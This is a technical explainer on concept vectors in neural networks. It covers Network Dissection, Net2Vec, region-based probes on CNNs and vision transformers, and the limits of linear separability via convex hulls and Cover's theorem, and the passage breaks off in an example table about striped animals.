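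Near the end of ResNet-50, TCAV would treat a photograph of a zebra as one positive example with 100,352 numbers. Concept segmentation treats it as 49 examples with 2,048 numbers each, one for each position in the activation map. The labels come from a mask, in which someone has marked every pixel of the photograph that shows a zebra. Positions on the zebra are positive examples, and those on the grass and sky are negative.

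The classifier uses the same weights at every position, so it needs only 2,048 of them. It also has to tell the zebra from the grass in the same picture, whereas a classifier for whole pictures could do well by detecting grassland. As Schwalbe points out, applying the weights everywhere amounts to adding a 1 × 1 convolution, a standard network layer that processes one position at a time. In one variant, the classifier takes in a window of several positions to get more context. The main drawback is the time needed for labeling, since outlining zebras takes far longer than marking whether each picture contains one.

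The usual score for a predicted mask $M$ and a true mask $L$ is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\lvert M \cap L \rvert}{\lvert M \cup L \rvert}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for two masks that don't overlap. Pixel accuracy would be misleading because, if a concept covers 5% of the pixels, an empty mask classifies 95% of them correctly but has an IoU of 0.

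### Network Dissection: one concept, one filter

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) look for concepts in single filters, the pattern detectors that each compute one channel. This approach makes the strictest assumption about how a network represents a concept. It allows only concept vectors with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so there is nothing to train.

Network Dissection introduced Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. It applies the following procedure to each filter $k$ and concept $c$.

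1. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the filter's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
2. Enlarge the filter's activation map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where it reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the concept's masks, adding up the intersections and the unions over the dataset before dividing one by the other.

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If this is true for several concepts, the filter gets the label of the one with the highest IoU.

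This is a low bar. Two masks of equal area can reach it while sharing less than 8% of that area. The bar is low partly because the threshold in the first step lets each filter mark only about 0.5% of all pixels. For a colour that covers 5% of them, the IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel has the right colour. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, singles out filters for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25 as good detectors. The choice of bar changes how many detectors a network has, but according to Bau and colleagues it hardly changes how networks rank by number of detectors.

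They also compared the labels with human judgement, using a version of AlexNet (an early image classifier) trained to recognise scenes. People could describe what activated 194 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these filters, and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Zhou and colleagues report that 114 of the 194 describable filters in the last layer responded to objects and 12 to colours. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 describable filters responded to colours.

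Any direction in the latent space might match some concept, so these results don't show that filters are special. An earlier study had found random combinations of units just as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating AlexNet's latent space, which replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all 256. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's predictions need not change. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. This suggests that a network doesn't need filters that match concepts, although ordinary training tends to produce them.

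### Net2Vec: a weighted sum of channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, doubt that one filter per concept is enough. A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share them. Net2Vec therefore learns a weight $w_k$ for each of the $K$ channels. At position $p$ of picture $x$, it predicts

$$M_p(x; w) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_{k,p}(x) > T_k]\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

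Here $A_{k,p}(x)$ is the activation of channel $k$, and the bracket is 1 if this activation exceeds the threshold from Network Dissection and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the final mask if this value is above one half, which means the weighted sum is positive. The list of weights is the concept vector.

The threshold discards a lot of information. Each channel exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions, so on average about 1.3 of AlexNet's 256 channels contribute to the sum at each position. Later versions of the method often use the raw activations instead.

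To find the weights, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{p} \bigl[\alpha \, M_p L_p + (1 - \alpha)(1 - M_p)(1 - L_p)\bigr]$$

over the $N$ training pictures that contain the concept, where $L_p$ is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. The first term in the bracket is large where prediction and mask agree that the concept is present, and the second where they agree that it is absent. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 minus the average share of the picture that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 5%, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so each concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. An empty mask and a completely full one then get the same loss, and only a mask in the right place does better than both.

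### A cat on a fluffy rug

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2 by 2 activation map. A cat fills the top row, and a fluffy rug lies at the bottom left. Channel 1 responds to fluffy surfaces and channel 2 to rugs. With the weights $w = (1, -2)$, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Position | Cat in the mask? | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Predicted cat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
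| Top left | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Top right | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Bottom left | no | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Bottom right | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Channel 1 marks three positions, two of which show the cat, so its IoU is 2/3. Channel 2 marks only the rug, so its IoU with the cat is 0. The weighted sum marks exactly the two cat positions, so its IoU is 1. Channel 2 would look useless for "cat" in Network Dissection, but with a negative weight it removes the one mistake that channel 1 makes.

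The example also shows why the minus sign in the loss matters. The cat covers half the picture, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The sigmoid turns the four sums into 0.73, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.5, and the loss is

$$-\bigl[0.5\,(0.73 + 0.73) + 0.5\,(0.73 + 0.5)\bigr] \approx -1.35$$

The opposite weights, $(-1, 2)$, mark only the rug and have a loss of about −0.65, so minimising the loss favours the right vector. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023), which fits a separate vector to each picture, prints the same formula without the minus sign but still minimises it. The right vector would then score 1.35 and the wrong one 0.65, so minimising would select the vector that marks the rug. Anyone implementing the printed formula needs to maximise it or restore the minus sign. The paper's masks fit the labels well, so the mistake is probably only in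 the printed formula.

Fong and Vedaldi call their loss a cross-entropy, but it uses $M_p$ and $1 - M_p$ where the usual cross-entropy uses $\log M_p$ and $\log(1 - M_p)$. At a position where the prediction is confidently wrong, the sigmoid is almost flat, so a small change in the weights barely changes their loss. With the logarithms, the same position would have a large effect on training. Mikriukov and colleagues add that the loss is no longer convex, so training can get stuck at weights that are not the best ones.

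### Single filters against combinations

Fong and Vedaldi compared weighted combinations of filters with single filters, mostly on an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. For each of the 682 Broden concepts with masks, they learned the weights and chose the best single filter on the same training pictures, then scored both on new ones. They also tested whether the filters could detect a concept somewhere in a picture, using each filter's average activation. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

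| Convolutional layer | Finding the region | Classifying the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combining filters improved the results two- to fourfold in the last layers of several networks trained with human labels, and five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as predicting a video's sound. Single filters also failed completely on many pictures of a concept, often because no activation passed the threshold.

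In the fifth layer, a single filter was still better than a combination of filters at finding the region for about a quarter of the concepts. This is weak evidence that those concepts have their own filters, because a combination can always reproduce a single filter by setting the other weights to zero. If the combination does worse, it was fitted badly. Most of these concepts had fewer than 100 training pictures or covered less than 1% of the image.

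Fong and Vedaldi measured how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest weights and retraining. When they used the fifth layer to find regions, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When they classified pictures, 15 filters were nearly enough for scenes, and most other categories levelled off by 50. The figure of 8 may be too low, because performance on materials and parts fell when more filters were available. Extra filters cannot remove information, so the drop again suggests unstable training.

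Concepts also shared filters. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable there because concepts outnumbered filters by more than ten to one.

These results are compatible with the rotation experiment, in which mixing the channels destroyed most of the detectors. A random rotation produces arbitrary combinations of filters, while Net2Vec searches for a combination that matches the concept. Single filters match concepts better than random directions do, and learned directions usually match them better still. Filters that match a concept well on their own also tend to get larger weights in the combination. In the fifth layer, a filter's own IoU for a concept correlated significantly with its weight for 82% of concepts, with negative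 weights counted as zero.

The size of the grid limits both methods. GoogLeNet's final layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, scored lower than a 14 by 14 layer of VGG16, another image classifier, but an earlier 14 by 14 layer of GoogLeNet scored higher than VGG16. A low score may therefore mean only that the grid is too coarse to outline the object.

### Which concepts have similar vectors

Because every concept now has a vector in the same space, one can compare concepts by the angle between their vectors. The cosine similarity is

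$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors nearest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when Fong and Vedaldi learned vectors for finding regions, and "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when they learned them for classifying whole pictures.

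The difference probably has more to do with the training examples than with AlexNet. A picture with a dog usually also shows a muzzle and paws, so the whole-picture labels for "dog", "muzzle" and "paw" nearly coincide. The region vectors are trained only on pictures that contain the concept, so the "dog" vector has to separate dogs from lawns and sofas, but rarely from cats. Net2Vec also computes the IoU only on pictures that contain the concept, so a vector could mark every cat in the dataset as a dog and still get a high score.

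### Does adding vectors combine concepts?

In language models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" famously gives a vector close to "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried similar sums with the region vectors:

| Sum | Nearest concepts (cosine) |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10), greenhouse (0.10) |
| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21), brown (0.18) |
| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29), brush (0.29), bush (0.28), green (0.25) |
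| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10), grass (0.09) |

Mikriukov and colleagues cite Net2Vec for the equation tree ≈ wood + green, but the result in the table is much weaker. "Green" is only the fifth concept on the list for tree − wood, and its cosine with that difference is 0.25, so even the best multiple of the "green" vector accounts for about 6% of the difference's squared length. The other cosines are small too. Among 682 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the nearest one to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with it. "Sky" coming first out of hundreds of concepts is still striking, but four sums are too few to establish a rule.

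The tree equation also mixes up two ways of combining concepts. A tree has wood in one place and green in another, while a green wooden bench is both at once and is not a tree. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, study the case in which one thing has both properties. They call concept vectors compositional if the vector for the combination is a weighted sum of the separate vectors, with positive weights:

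$$R(\text{red sphere}) = w_1 R(\text{red}) + w_2 R(\text{sphere})$$

They tested this on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, bird photographs labelled by colour and size, and true and false statements on three topics. For each concept, they averaged the embeddings (activation vectors) of all the examples that showed it. The picture embeddings came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then trained a linear model to predict a combination, such as "red sphere", from each example's cosine similarity to "red" and to "sphere". The scores are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

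| Source of the vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal component analysis (no labels) | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Vectors learned from labelled examples combined perfectly in the artificial pictures and less well in natural data. The test is also easier to meet than the definition, because a linear model given reliable scores for "red" and "sphere" can detect red spheres by checking whether the sum of the two scores is high, regardless of where the vector for "red sphere" lies.

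Stein and colleagues also found that vectors that detect their own concepts well can still combine badly. One unsupervised method ranked a coloured shape with the concept above one without it 91% of the time, but scored only 0.78 on combinations. Accumulated detection errors may explain some of that loss. But good detection alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful sum, because many different vectors can separate red objects from blue ones, and each gives a different sum with "sphere". In the data where sums worked, vectors for different kinds of property, such as colour and shape, were nearly at right angles. Vectors for two colours were not, but an object can't be entirely red and entirely blue at once.

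Two concepts can also appear in one picture without applying to the same thing. Lee and colleagues note that a picture containing "fluffy" and "ear" need not contain a "fluffy ear", since something else may be fluffy. Region vectors are better suited to this problem than whole-picture vectors because one can require both concepts at the same position.

### Object detectors and vision transformers

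An object detector draws a box around every object in a picture. Region vectors suit detectors because a street scene may contain a dozen cars and people. A user may also want to know whether a pedestrian detector represents heads or legs, which it never outputs. Convolutional detectors have activation maps like those of classifiers, so the same procedure works. The main complication is that detectors often have branches with grids of different sizes. Mikriukov and colleagues tested YOLOv5, a widely used detector, by fitting a vector to each picture. The average IoU was 0.54 in the layer with the coarsest grid and 0.67 in the layers tested just before and after it.

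Vision transformers have no activation maps. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The network processes a list of these 196 tokens, plus an extra one that collects information for classification. To apply region vectors, Mikriukov and colleagues drop the extra token and arrange the others according to their patches' positions in the image. The result is a 14 by 14 grid with 768 channels, which can be treated like the output of a convolutional layer.

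This assumes that a token still describes its own patch after many layers. In a convolutional network, the activations at a position depend mostly on nearby parts of the image. In a transformer, attention can bring information from every other token into each token, so the token for a dog's ear may later hold information about the whole scene. Lee and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle to applying region-based methods to transformers.

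With one vector per picture, the average IoU on ViT-B/16 was between 0.66 and 0.69 in the first four layers tested and fell to 0.55 in the last. This is weak evidence that the tokens keep a fair amount of information about their positions, because each vector had 768 weights to fit 196 positions and was scored on the picture it was fitted to. With that many weights, a linear classifier can reproduce almost any mask. Fitting a vector to some pictures and scoring it on others would be a better test.

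Rearranging the tokens into a grid worked better for some transformers than for others. SWIN compares tokens only within small windows that it merges in later layers, and in the earliest layer tested, 97% of the attempts to fit a vector failed completely. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the windows, which can split an object into parts that the network has not yet connected. SWIN's early layers also have far more positions than channels, which makes any mask harder to fit. In DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, only the tokens in the first half of the transformer correspond to places in the picture. Those in the second half stand for candidate objects, so they can't be arranged into a grid.

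## What the methods assume, and what linear separability means

Reading a classifier's weights as a network's direction for "striped" assumes several things about the network, and a layer can satisfy some of these assumptions but not others. The best known is that a flat boundary separates the striped examples from the rest. For the small sets of pictures that most users collect, meeting this assumption reveals almost nothing about the network, because a flat boundary would separate the pictures however they were labelled.

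### Five claims behind a concept vector

The claims below build on each other. From the second claim on, each example shows one claim failing while the earlier ones hold. The layers in these examples have only one or two units, so the numbers are easy to check.

1. The layer encodes the concept, meaning that inputs with the concept produce systematically different activations from inputs without it. This fails for "red" if the network converts every picture to shades of grey before processing it.
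2. A hyperplane separates the examples. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activation is −1 or 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for all others. The unit encodes the concept perfectly, but no threshold puts −1 and 1 on one side and 0 on the other.
3. The examples form one group, apart from those of other concepts. Suppose nearby cars produce activations around (−5, 1), distant cars around (5, 1), and pictures without cars around (0, 0). A line at height 0.5 separates the cars from the rest, but their average, (0, 1), resembles no car. If lorries also lie around (5, 1) and the user's negative examples include none, the line will count lorries as cars.
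4. The hyperplane's normal, the weight vector at right angles to it, is the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose the concept raises unit 1 by 1, while brightness raises or lowers both units together. Pictures without the concept then lie on a streak through (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and pictures with it on a streak through (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The line halfway between the streaks has the normal (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction, (1, 0).
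5. The direction is stable across samples, layers and positions. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, left and right. Pictures with the object on the left give the direction (1, 0), and pictures with it on the right give (0, 1). Each vector is correct for its own pictures, but the two are at right angles.

Predicting a concept only requires that the layer encode it and that a hyperplane separate examples of the concept from other examples. TCAV also measures how the network's output for a class changes along the hyperplane's weight vector, so that vector has to be the concept's direction. Quoting a single TCAV score for "striped" also assumes that another set of striped pictures would have given a similar vector. Net2Vec uses the same weights across the whole image, which only makes sense if the concept's direction is the same at every position. A related idea in research on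 language models is the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions.

Whether a layer encodes a concept depends on how powerful a classifier one allows, since a powerful enough classifier can learn almost any labels. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) sets a stricter standard, called concept smoothness. The latent space must divide into a region with mostly positive examples and a region with mostly negative ones, and two nearby points in a densely populated area must belong to the same region. The unit with activations of −1, 0 and 1 meets this standard. So does the paper's example of a layer that linearly separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras from one another but not striped animals from plain ones.

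The groups that activations form in a layer may also differ from the concepts that people name. In a small pilot study on handwritten digits, *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš fitted classifiers with curved boundaries to each layer of a three-layer network. Some were trained to recognise visual concepts chosen in advance, and others to recognise clusters that an algorithm had found in the same activations. Both kinds became more accurate towards the output, but the clusters were easier to recognise than the concepts. This is unsurprising, since the algorithm groups points that lie close together, and the examples of a concept need not do so.

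### When a hyperplane separates two sets

Let $A^+$ and $A^-$ be the activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. The two sets are linearly separable if there is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w \cdot a + b > 0 \ \text{ for all } a \in A^+, \qquad w \cdot a + b < 0 \ \text{ for all } a \in A^-.$$

A single example on the wrong side is enough to break the condition.

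There is an equivalent test that doesn't mention hyperplanes. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(A) = \Bigl\{ \sum_j \lambda_j a_j \;:\; \lambda_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j \lambda_j = 1 \Bigr\}$$

In a plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a version that also covers infinite sets.

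The first half of the proof assumes that a hyperplane separates the sets. Then $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for every positive example, and therefore for every weighted average of them. It is negative for every point in the hull of the negative examples, so the hulls have no point in common. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, there are two points, one in each hull, that are as close together as possible. The hyperplane that bisects the segment between them at a right angle has one hull on each side. It is also the separating hyperplane with the widest margin, which is the one a support vector machine computes.

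For example, if the positive examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the negative ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hulls are the two diagonals of a square. They cross at (0.5, 0.5), so no line separates the sets. A shared point proves that the sets are not linearly separable, whereas a linear classifier that fails to reach 100% accuracy may just need more training. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find either a separating hyperplane or a shared point.

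Adding pictures never shrinks the convex hulls, so sets that are not linearly separable stay that way. It can enlarge the hulls until they intersect, so no finite sample can prove that a hyperplane separates all possible pictures of cars from all others.

### A threshold without a scale

Separability requires the score $w \cdot a + b$ to have the right sign. Exact linear encoding requires it to equal the label itself, 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one. A layer with an exact encoding also separates the concept, since a threshold of one half then sorts the examples. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, shows that the converse is false with four inputs to a layer with one unit:

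| Activation | Label | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 |

A threshold of 2.5 sorts the four activations correctly. But a linear function $wa + b$ that returns 0 at both 1 and 2 must have $w + b = 0$ and $2w + b = 0$, so $w = b = 0$ and the function also returns 0 at 3 and 4. The last column shows the line that comes closest to the labels, $0.4a - 0.5$.

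This matters when interpreting the size of a score or of a step along the concept vector. The steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 both raise the fitted score by 0.4, but only the first changes the label. Exact encodings would also be easier to combine, because one could compute "striped and hoofed" by multiplying the two scores. If the concepts are only linearly separable, one has to apply a threshold to each score first.

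To measure how far a concept is from an exact encoding, Quigley divides the error of the best linear fit by the error of the best constant:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert}$$

Here $y$ is the list of labels, $\bar{y}$ their average and $\hat{y}$ the list of fitted scores. An exact encoding has $\delta = 0$, and a linear function that does no better than a constant has $\delta = 1$. The four inputs above have $\delta \approx 0.45$.

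Quigley applied this to two sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, which represent each word by 300 numbers. The properties were features that people list when they describe everyday things, and categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. None of the properties had an exact encoding. The median $\delta$ was between 0.51 and 0.89, and the lowest for any property was 0.25. For GloVe, the medians were 0.51 for the features and 0.89 for the categories, while random vectors would give about 0.66 and 0.98. The word vectors are closer to an exact encoding than random vectors are, but still far from one. Most of the properties were nevertheless separable. "Urban area", for instance, was separable in GloVe with a $\delta$ of 0.68.

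### Why a hundred pictures always separate

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a hyperplane can divide a set of points. His theorem applies to points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in ordinary space that no four lie on a plane. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points as positive or negative. In $d$ dimensions, the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

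$$N(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

For points in a plane, where $d = 2$, this gives:

| Points | Labellings | Separable labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |

For four points at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate the two labellings in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels, as in the example with the crossing diagonals.

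When $n$ is at most $d + 1$, the formula gives $2^n$, so a hyperplane can separate the points under every possible labelling. This also follows from the equations $w \cdot a_j + b = y_j$, one for each point, which have $d + 1$ unknowns, the entries of $w$ and the constant $b$. There are at least as many unknowns as equations, so if the points are in general position, a solution exists for any labels $y_j$, and it encodes them linearly and exactly.

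Suppose a user collects 50 striped pictures and 50 plain ones, and describes each by the 2,048 channel averages near the end of ResNet-50. Since 100 is far below the limit of 2,049, a hyperplane can separate the pictures under any of the $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) possible labellings. The classifier can therefore get every training picture right even if the user assigns the labels by tossing a coin. Using all 100,352 activations instead of the averages raises the limit to 100,353 pictures.

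Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, ran almost exactly this experiment. For each of 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, such as dogs, cars and buildings, they fitted a classifier to the ResNet-50 activations of 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training pictures, even after averaging each channel over the grid. They attribute this separability to the large number of dimensions. Cover's theorem implies that 148 random splits of the same pictures would have been just as separable, so the result is no evidence that ResNet-50 represents these objects.

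Real activations may not be in general position, since many of them are zero and a dataset may contain the same picture twice. But with 100 pictures, the theorem fails only if one activation vector is an exact combination of the others, with weights that add up to 1. Apart from duplicates, this is unlikely in 2,048 dimensions.

With more pictures, separability becomes informative. The share of labellings of $n$ pictures that a hyperplane can separate in $d$ dimensions equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. In 2,048 dimensions, this share is almost 1 with 3,000 pictures, exactly one half with 4,098, and almost 0 with 5,000. A user who found that "striped" was separable in a balanced set of 5,000 pictures would have learned something about the network.

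### When positions outnumber channels

Methods for image regions get many examples from few pictures because every position in a picture is an example. With a 7 by 7 grid, 100 pictures provide 4,900 activation-map pixels with 2,048 channels each. A hyperplane could separate almost no random labelling of that many points. Because the classifier can fail, its success is more informative than it would be with fewer points.

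This depends on sharing the weights across positions and pictures. In ViT-B/16, for example, a vector fitted to a single picture can reproduce almost any mask. Ten pictures have 1,960 positions with 768 channels each, and almost no random set of masks for them would be separable. One of the probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on masks had separate weights for each grid position. At each position, it had only 100 vectors to fit in 2,048 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem it could fit almost any set of labels. Sharing the weights across positions raised its accuracy at predicting whether a new picture contained the object from 63% to 73%.

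The counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Neighbouring positions have similar activations and usually the same label, so 4,900 positions are a weaker test than 4,900 unrelated pictures. Strict separability is also a harsh standard for masks. A position on the edge of a zebra covers both zebra and grass, and its label depends on how someone rounded the mask. One such position on the wrong side makes separability fail even if the vector outlines every zebra well, which is a good reason to report IoU instead.

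### Held-out pictures, controls and penalties

The simplest remedy is to test the classifier on new pictures. A classifier trained on random labels would be right about half the time on these, however well it did in training. The probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues averaged 81% on 200 new pictures per concept, so the activations hold information that helps predict the objects. The fitted hyperplanes separated the training pictures perfectly, but the errors on new pictures show that they do not separate the objects in general.

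Held-out accuracy cannot show that a probe learned the intended concept, because held-out pictures usually share the peculiarities of the training pictures. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 pictures that a first probe had wrongly marked as showing the object. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these pictures from ordinary negative ones. Although its training included no pictures of the object, the second probe detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%. About three quarters of the first probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from things that tend to accompany the object or look like it. For cars, visualisations suggested that these included roads and vegetation.

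Another remedy is to keep the real labels and replace the activations, either with those of an untrained network or, as Quigley does, with random vectors. This is more informative than a control with random labels, like the one Hewitt and Liang used on words. Their probes could memorise a tag for each recurring word, but separate pictures have no recurring part to memorise. If a user labels 100 pictures at random, a linear classifier can reach 100% accuracy on them and will get about 50% on new ones for almost any layer of almost any network, so the control gives no information about the layer.

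Without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has no best solution when the examples are separable. A positive example with a score of 2 contributes $\log(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$ to the loss. Doubling the weights and the constant raises the score to 4 and lowers the contribution to 0.018. Each further doubling lowers it again, so the weights would grow forever if training never stopped. The direction of the weights also depends on the training algorithm, since many hyperplanes fit equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent tends towards the hyperplane with the widest margin, while Adam, another common algorithm, leads to noticeably different vectors.

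A penalty on the squared length of the weight vector makes the solution unique. However, it favors short vectors, and a vector's length need not reflect how the network represents the concept. Nor does the penalty make separability on the training pictures more surprising. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose not to use one because nobody knows how the weights of a real concept should be distributed. Giving each channel the same weight at every position is easier to justify for a convolutional network, which processes all positions in nearly the same way. In a repeat of their experiment, sharing weights this way cut their number by a factor of 49 and raised held-out accuracy from 83% to 85%.

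### One concept against another, and against all the rest

Separability also depends on the negative examples. Suppose one concept lies at (0, 0) and four others lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). A line can separate the central concept from any one of the others, but not from all four at once, because (0, 0) is the average of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and so lies in the convex hull of the four.

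Zhang and colleagues state the two conditions formally. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are sets of examples, and $C_j \setminus C_i$ contains the examples of $C_j$ that do not also belong to $C_i$, then for finite sets pairwise separability means

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C_i) \cap \mathrm{Conv}(C_j \setminus C_i) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } j \ne i,$$

and one-against-rest separability means

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C_i) \cap \mathrm{Conv}\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \ne i} (C_j \setminus C_i)\Bigr) = \varnothing.$$

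The one-against-rest condition is stricter than the pairwise one. If only the pairwise condition holds, a concept can still be isolated by combining hyperplanes, one for each other concept. With ten concepts, this takes at most nine hyperplanes per concept, or 90 in total, and each concept then has up to nine vectors instead of one. TCAV users face the same choice. A relative CAV for "striped" against "dotted" needs only a pairwise boundary, while a CAV with random pictures as negatives is closer to one-against-rest.

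Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight artificial concepts in a plane. They trained sparse autoencoders, in which each unit marks the points on one side of a line, and scored the units with F1, which is 1 when the marked points match the concept exactly. For a concept at the edge, one unit reached an F1 of 1. For a concept surrounded by others, the best single unit in one autoencoder reached 0.405, and seven units together reached 0.887. The autoencoder was not trained to isolate this concept, so a different line might score higher than 0.405.

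In real networks, one hyperplane often comes close to separating a concept from all the rest. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 768-dimensional activations from DINOv3, an image model, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. The classifier for tench, a kind of fish, was wrong about once in 100,000 cases on the data it was fitted to. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, linear probes identified the first letter of new words and word fragments with 95.8% accuracy. Neither result meets the strict definition of linear separability, and the Imagenette categories are easy to tell apart.

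Quigley's word vectors provide a stricter test, with random vectors as a control. The test had no power for the features that people list, because there were only 532 words in 300 dimensions, and by Cover's formula a hyperplane can separate about 99.9% of all labellings of that many points. Every feature was separable in both the word vectors and the random vectors. The WordNet test used 6,271 nouns for GloVe and 5,257 for word2vec, and checked whether a hyperplane separated each category from all the other nouns.

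| Nouns in the category | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 137 of 137 | 112 of 112 |
| 100 to 200 | 19 of 22 | 21 of 24 |
| More than 200 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 7 |
| All categories | 159 of 171 | 136 of 143 |
| All categories, random vectors | 87 of 171 | 80 of 143 |

About half of the categories were separable even with random vectors, because a hyperplane can cut off a small group of points much more easily than it can split a set in half. But the random vectors never separated a category with more than 63 nouns. GloVe separated 62 of the 74 categories above that size, which is evidence that its vectors are organised by meaning.

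The failures included broad, abstract categories such as "action", "activity" and "content". But "district" and "administrative district" also failed in GloVe, even though they were the two categories that a linear function predicted most accurately for new nouns. With thousands of nouns, a few unusual ones are enough to make the hulls meet.

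## Concepts that no single hyperplane can separate

Other concepts cannot be separated by a single hyperplane because of how the network arranges whole groups of examples in its latent space. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that ordinary training does not discourage such arrangements. They replace the concept vector with a region of the latent space whose boundary can curve.

### Separable classes, inseparable stripes

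Their argument is about the last layer before the output of a classifier.

1. The network computes the score of each class $k$ as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $\alpha_k \cdot a + \beta_k$. The boundary between classes $k$ and $l$ is therefore a hyperplane, $(\alpha_k - \alpha_l) \cdot a + (\beta_k - \beta_l) = 0$.
2. Training rewards correct classes, so a successful network has to put any two classes on opposite sides of such a hyperplane.
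3. Training doesn't use the concept labels. Nobody tells the network which animals have stripes.
4. A concept can cover several classes, and a hyperplane that separates the classes one by one need not separate a group of them from the rest.

The four classes in their example are tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the layer has two units, all pictures of the same animal land near one point, and the weights $\alpha_k$ for each class equal the coordinates of that class's point.

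| Animal | Position | Striped? | Tiger score | Zebra score | Lion score | Cow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
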